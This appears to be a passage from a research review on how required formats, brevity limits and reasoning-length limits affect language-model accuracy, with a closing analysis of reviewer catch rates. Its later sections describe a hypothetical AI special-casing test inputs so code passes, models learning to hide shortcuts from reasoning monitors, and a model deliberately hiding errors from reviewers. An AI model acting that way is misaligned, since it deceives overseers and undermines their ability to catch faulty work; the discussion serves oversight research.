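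*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found large losses in accuracy from required formats, in models that are now very old. On grade-school maths, Claude 3 Haiku averaged 87% when the prompt asked for JSON and 23% when it also specified the fields, although the second figure varied widely with the wording. Field order could also lower accuracy. On a word puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the model answered without working anything out first. Some formats improved accuracy when the model only had to choose from a list, such as a list of medical diagnoses.

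The effect of requiring a format on accuracy varies among newer models. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on maths, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% with no required format and 57.3% when the prompt asked for one. Asking for Markdown, which uses headings that also help human readers, lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no average drop in accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.

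Fan found that even closed models can perform worse if the format is demanding. His template had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, its approach, checked steps and the final answer. This is close to what a reviewer might want. AIME, in the last row, is a difficult maths contest.

| Model and task | Free-form answer | JSON template |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hard maths | 89.3% | 88.7% |
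| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard maths, up to 2,048 tokens | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard maths, up to 8,192 tokens | not tested | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, AIME | 96.2% | 91.0% |

Haiku's score fell mostly because 49% of its answers hit the shorter limit. With a template that had one field for reasoning, it scored 90.3%. The number of fields therefore mattered more than JSON itself, which may be why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model with a simpler format.

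The fall for Opus 4.7 could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The result for Sonnet is also less reliable than it looks. When Fan repeated one of Sonnet's template tests twice, it scored 60% and then 63%, compared with 93% originally. Fan attributes this to a change in how the company ran the model, but he couldn't confirm it.

Formatting the answer after solving the problem recovers most of the loss. In Fan's test, Haiku scored 89% with no template, 54% with one, and 82% when it reasoned freely before filling in the template. Lee and colleagues found that a separate formatting step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, though it roughly doubled the number of tokens. An AI should therefore finish its code before it fills in a template for the reviewer.

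Researchers disagree about whether software should enforce a format by blocking every token that would break it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that blocking can't reduce accuracy if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the correct answer fits the format. Suppose a model is about to give a one-token answer, with a 60% chance of the right one and a 10% chance of something in the wrong format. Blocking the wrong format raises the chance of the right answer to 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 67%. In their experiments, accuracy was the same or higher when the format was enforced.

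That argument depends on counting a badly formatted right answer as wrong, which makes sense when software reads the output but less when a person does, since a person can usually read past a missing bracket. Other results are also less favourable to enforcing a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing JSON lowered one small model's score by 1.2 points and another's by 25.3. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), enforcement made small models take between 3.6 and 8.2 times as long on grade-school maths. A developer should test the particular model before enforcing a format.

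A valid format also doesn't show that the answer is correct. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a small model required to follow a strict format may give a wrong answer that fits the format perfectly.

### Shorter answers and tidier code

Brevity instructions have made at least one widely used coding agent worse. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps where it runs a command or edits a file). It also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

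According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing found no harm from the limits. The company then ran a broader set of tests while investigating complaints about Claude Code, which also had two unrelated causes. On one of these tests, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the limits. Anthropic withdrew them four days after introducing them.

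The limit on text between tool calls may have caused most of the loss in capability, because an agent can use that text to work out what to do next. This is a guess, since Anthropic reported only the combined effect, but it would be easy to test. A team that only wants shorter reports could limit only the final response.

Brevity can also improve accuracy. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) told models to answer maths problems in under 50 words and reading questions in under 10. Large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, apparently because their longer answers had introduced errors.

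However, Hakim used only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because small models had done better on them than large ones. Almost any change to the prompt might have helped large models on problems selected this way. If the limit had no effect on the other problems, the overall gain would be about 2 percentage points. The limit also did not help large models catch up with small ones on questions that required combining several sentences from a passage.

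Training models to give short answers may be safer than setting a word limit. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes models for images and text that learned to be concise from carefully chosen examples. They remained competitive with similar models, and their answers weren't shorter just because they refused more questions.

An automatic formatter can do some of the tidying after the model has written the code, without reducing accuracy or using more tokens. Dividing code into functions is harder to leave until later because a mistake can change what the program does, so a team would have to run its tests again.

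Modular code also needs some extra tokens for its function headers. This is a minor drawback if the model stays as accurate, and Robeyns's experiment with a code-quality reward suggests that it can.

### Limits on the reasoning before the answer

A developer can also limit the reasoning trace, which a reviewer may never read. This can reduce capability more than shortening the final output does, because the answer depends on the reasoning.

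*The Coupling Tax* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model was right 87% of the time when it answered directly in at most 256 tokens, but only 56% of the time when it had 256 tokens for reasoning and another 256 for its answer. The accuracy fell because the reasoning stopped too soon, not because the answer lacked space.

*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) tested models with their reasoning cut off at different points, up to 28,000 tokens. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then began to level off. Some models did worse on certain tasks with more reasoning. Asking for a limit in the prompt didn't work reliably, so the researchers had to end the reasoning themselves.

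Training can shorten reasoning more selectively. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's confidence in each token to identify the passages that seem to matter least, and penalises them when a trace runs too long. In one trace, an early "Wait" came just before the model identified its misreading of the problem. A much later "Wait" led the model to recheck a step it had already confirmed, which wasted about 700 tokens.

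On four sets of maths problems, one version of this method cut the average output of Qwen-8B from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.7%. The method did lower the accuracy of DeepScaleR-1.5B, from 59.6% to 56.1%.

Zeng and colleagues also report that their small models beat some much larger ones under similar length limits, but this is weak evidence of the larger models' ability. Kimi, a model with a trillion parameters, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and solved none of the problems, almost certainly because a limit cut off every answer.

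### Why pressure on the reasoning is risky

A reasoning trace can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the final output. Suppose the shop's AI writes in its trace, "The tests only use orders of €20 and €80, so I'll just make those work." The code passes every test, but a person or program that reads the trace can still catch the shortcut.

If the developer rewards traces that look sensible to a checker, the model can earn the reward by abandoning the shortcut, or by keeping it and no longer mentioning it. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on the reasoning could make a model more likely to hide its intentions, as well as less accurate. They didn't test this in their experiment.

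A length limit could remove incriminating sentences even though it isn't aimed at them. Zeng and colleagues penalised passages in which the model had low confidence, and these might include passages expressing doubt about whether a shortcut is allowed. This is speculation, because they measured accuracy and length but not what a monitor could detect.

Leaving the reasoning unconstrained doesn't guarantee that people can follow it. The solver's output in Kim and Lee's method could become as hard to follow as that of Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only model, since only the translator is trained to be clear. But a developer can at least keep the solver's trace for monitoring and give the reviewer the translation.

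### How much better must reviewers become?

Whether a loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how many wrong outputs get past the reviewer:

wrong approvals per output = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − catch rate)

If a model is 80% accurate and reviewers catch 40% of its errors, they wrongly approve 12 of every 100 outputs (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). If a style constraint lowers accuracy to 60%, reviewers must catch 70% of errors to keep wrong approvals at the same level (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12).

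The table applies the same calculation to measured losses, assuming that reviewers catch 40% of errors to begin with.

| Source of the loss | Accuracy | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Training for checkability (Kirchner and colleagues) | 80% → 60% | 70% |
| Joint method (Kim and Lee) | 57.0% → 22.3% | 67% |
| Solver and translator (Kim and Lee) | 57.0% → 56.9% | 40.1% |
| Asking open-weight models for a format (Lee and colleagues) | 61.5% → 57.3% | 46% |
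| JSON template for Opus 4.7 (Fan) | 96.2% → 91.0% | 75% |

A small loss can matter a lot for an accurate model. In the last row, Opus 4.7 lost only about 5 points, but its wrong answers rose from 5 to 12 out of 133. Reviewers would have to improve more to offset that loss than to offset the 20-point loss in the first row.

In Kirchner and colleagues' study, contractors made roughly twice as many mistakes reviewing the correctness-only model's solutions as reviewing the checkable model's. But the checkable model made twice as many errors. If wrong approvals followed the same pattern as contractors' mistakes overall, contractors missed about half as large a share of the checkable model's errors, so roughly the same number of errors would get past them with either model. This is only an estimate, because the published results combine wrong approvals with false alarms.

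### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts wrong approvals but not the useful work that a less accurate model fails to produce. Assuming no false alarms, the two situations in the first row of the table look like this for 100 outputs:

| | 80% accurate, 40% caught | 60% accurate, 70% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs approved | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong outputs sent back | 8 | 28 |
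| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 13% | 17% |

With the less accurate model, the team has to redo 20 more outputs. The approved work is also less reliable, because it still contains 12 errors but fewer correct outputs. To bring the share of approved outputs that are wrong back down to 13%, reviewers would need to catch 77.5% of errors instead of 70%.

False alarms would add to the loss, since each one sends correct work back. A constraint that makes reviewers faster could offset some of this, but a separate rewriting step adds delay and expense. The formula also counts all errors as equally harmful, although a team might accept several confusing variable names to prevent one wrong payment.

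The catch rate may change with the model's accuracy. A better model may make subtler mistakes, and reviewers who rarely find any may stop looking carefully. A precise procedure doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person can get even a prescribed check wrong, and that an honest model can fail to answer a reasonable question about its work.

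The catch rate is an average over the mistakes a model happens to make. A model that deliberately hid its errors would make the kinds that reviewers tend to miss. Reviewers who catch 70% of ordinary mistakes might catch very few of these hidden ones.
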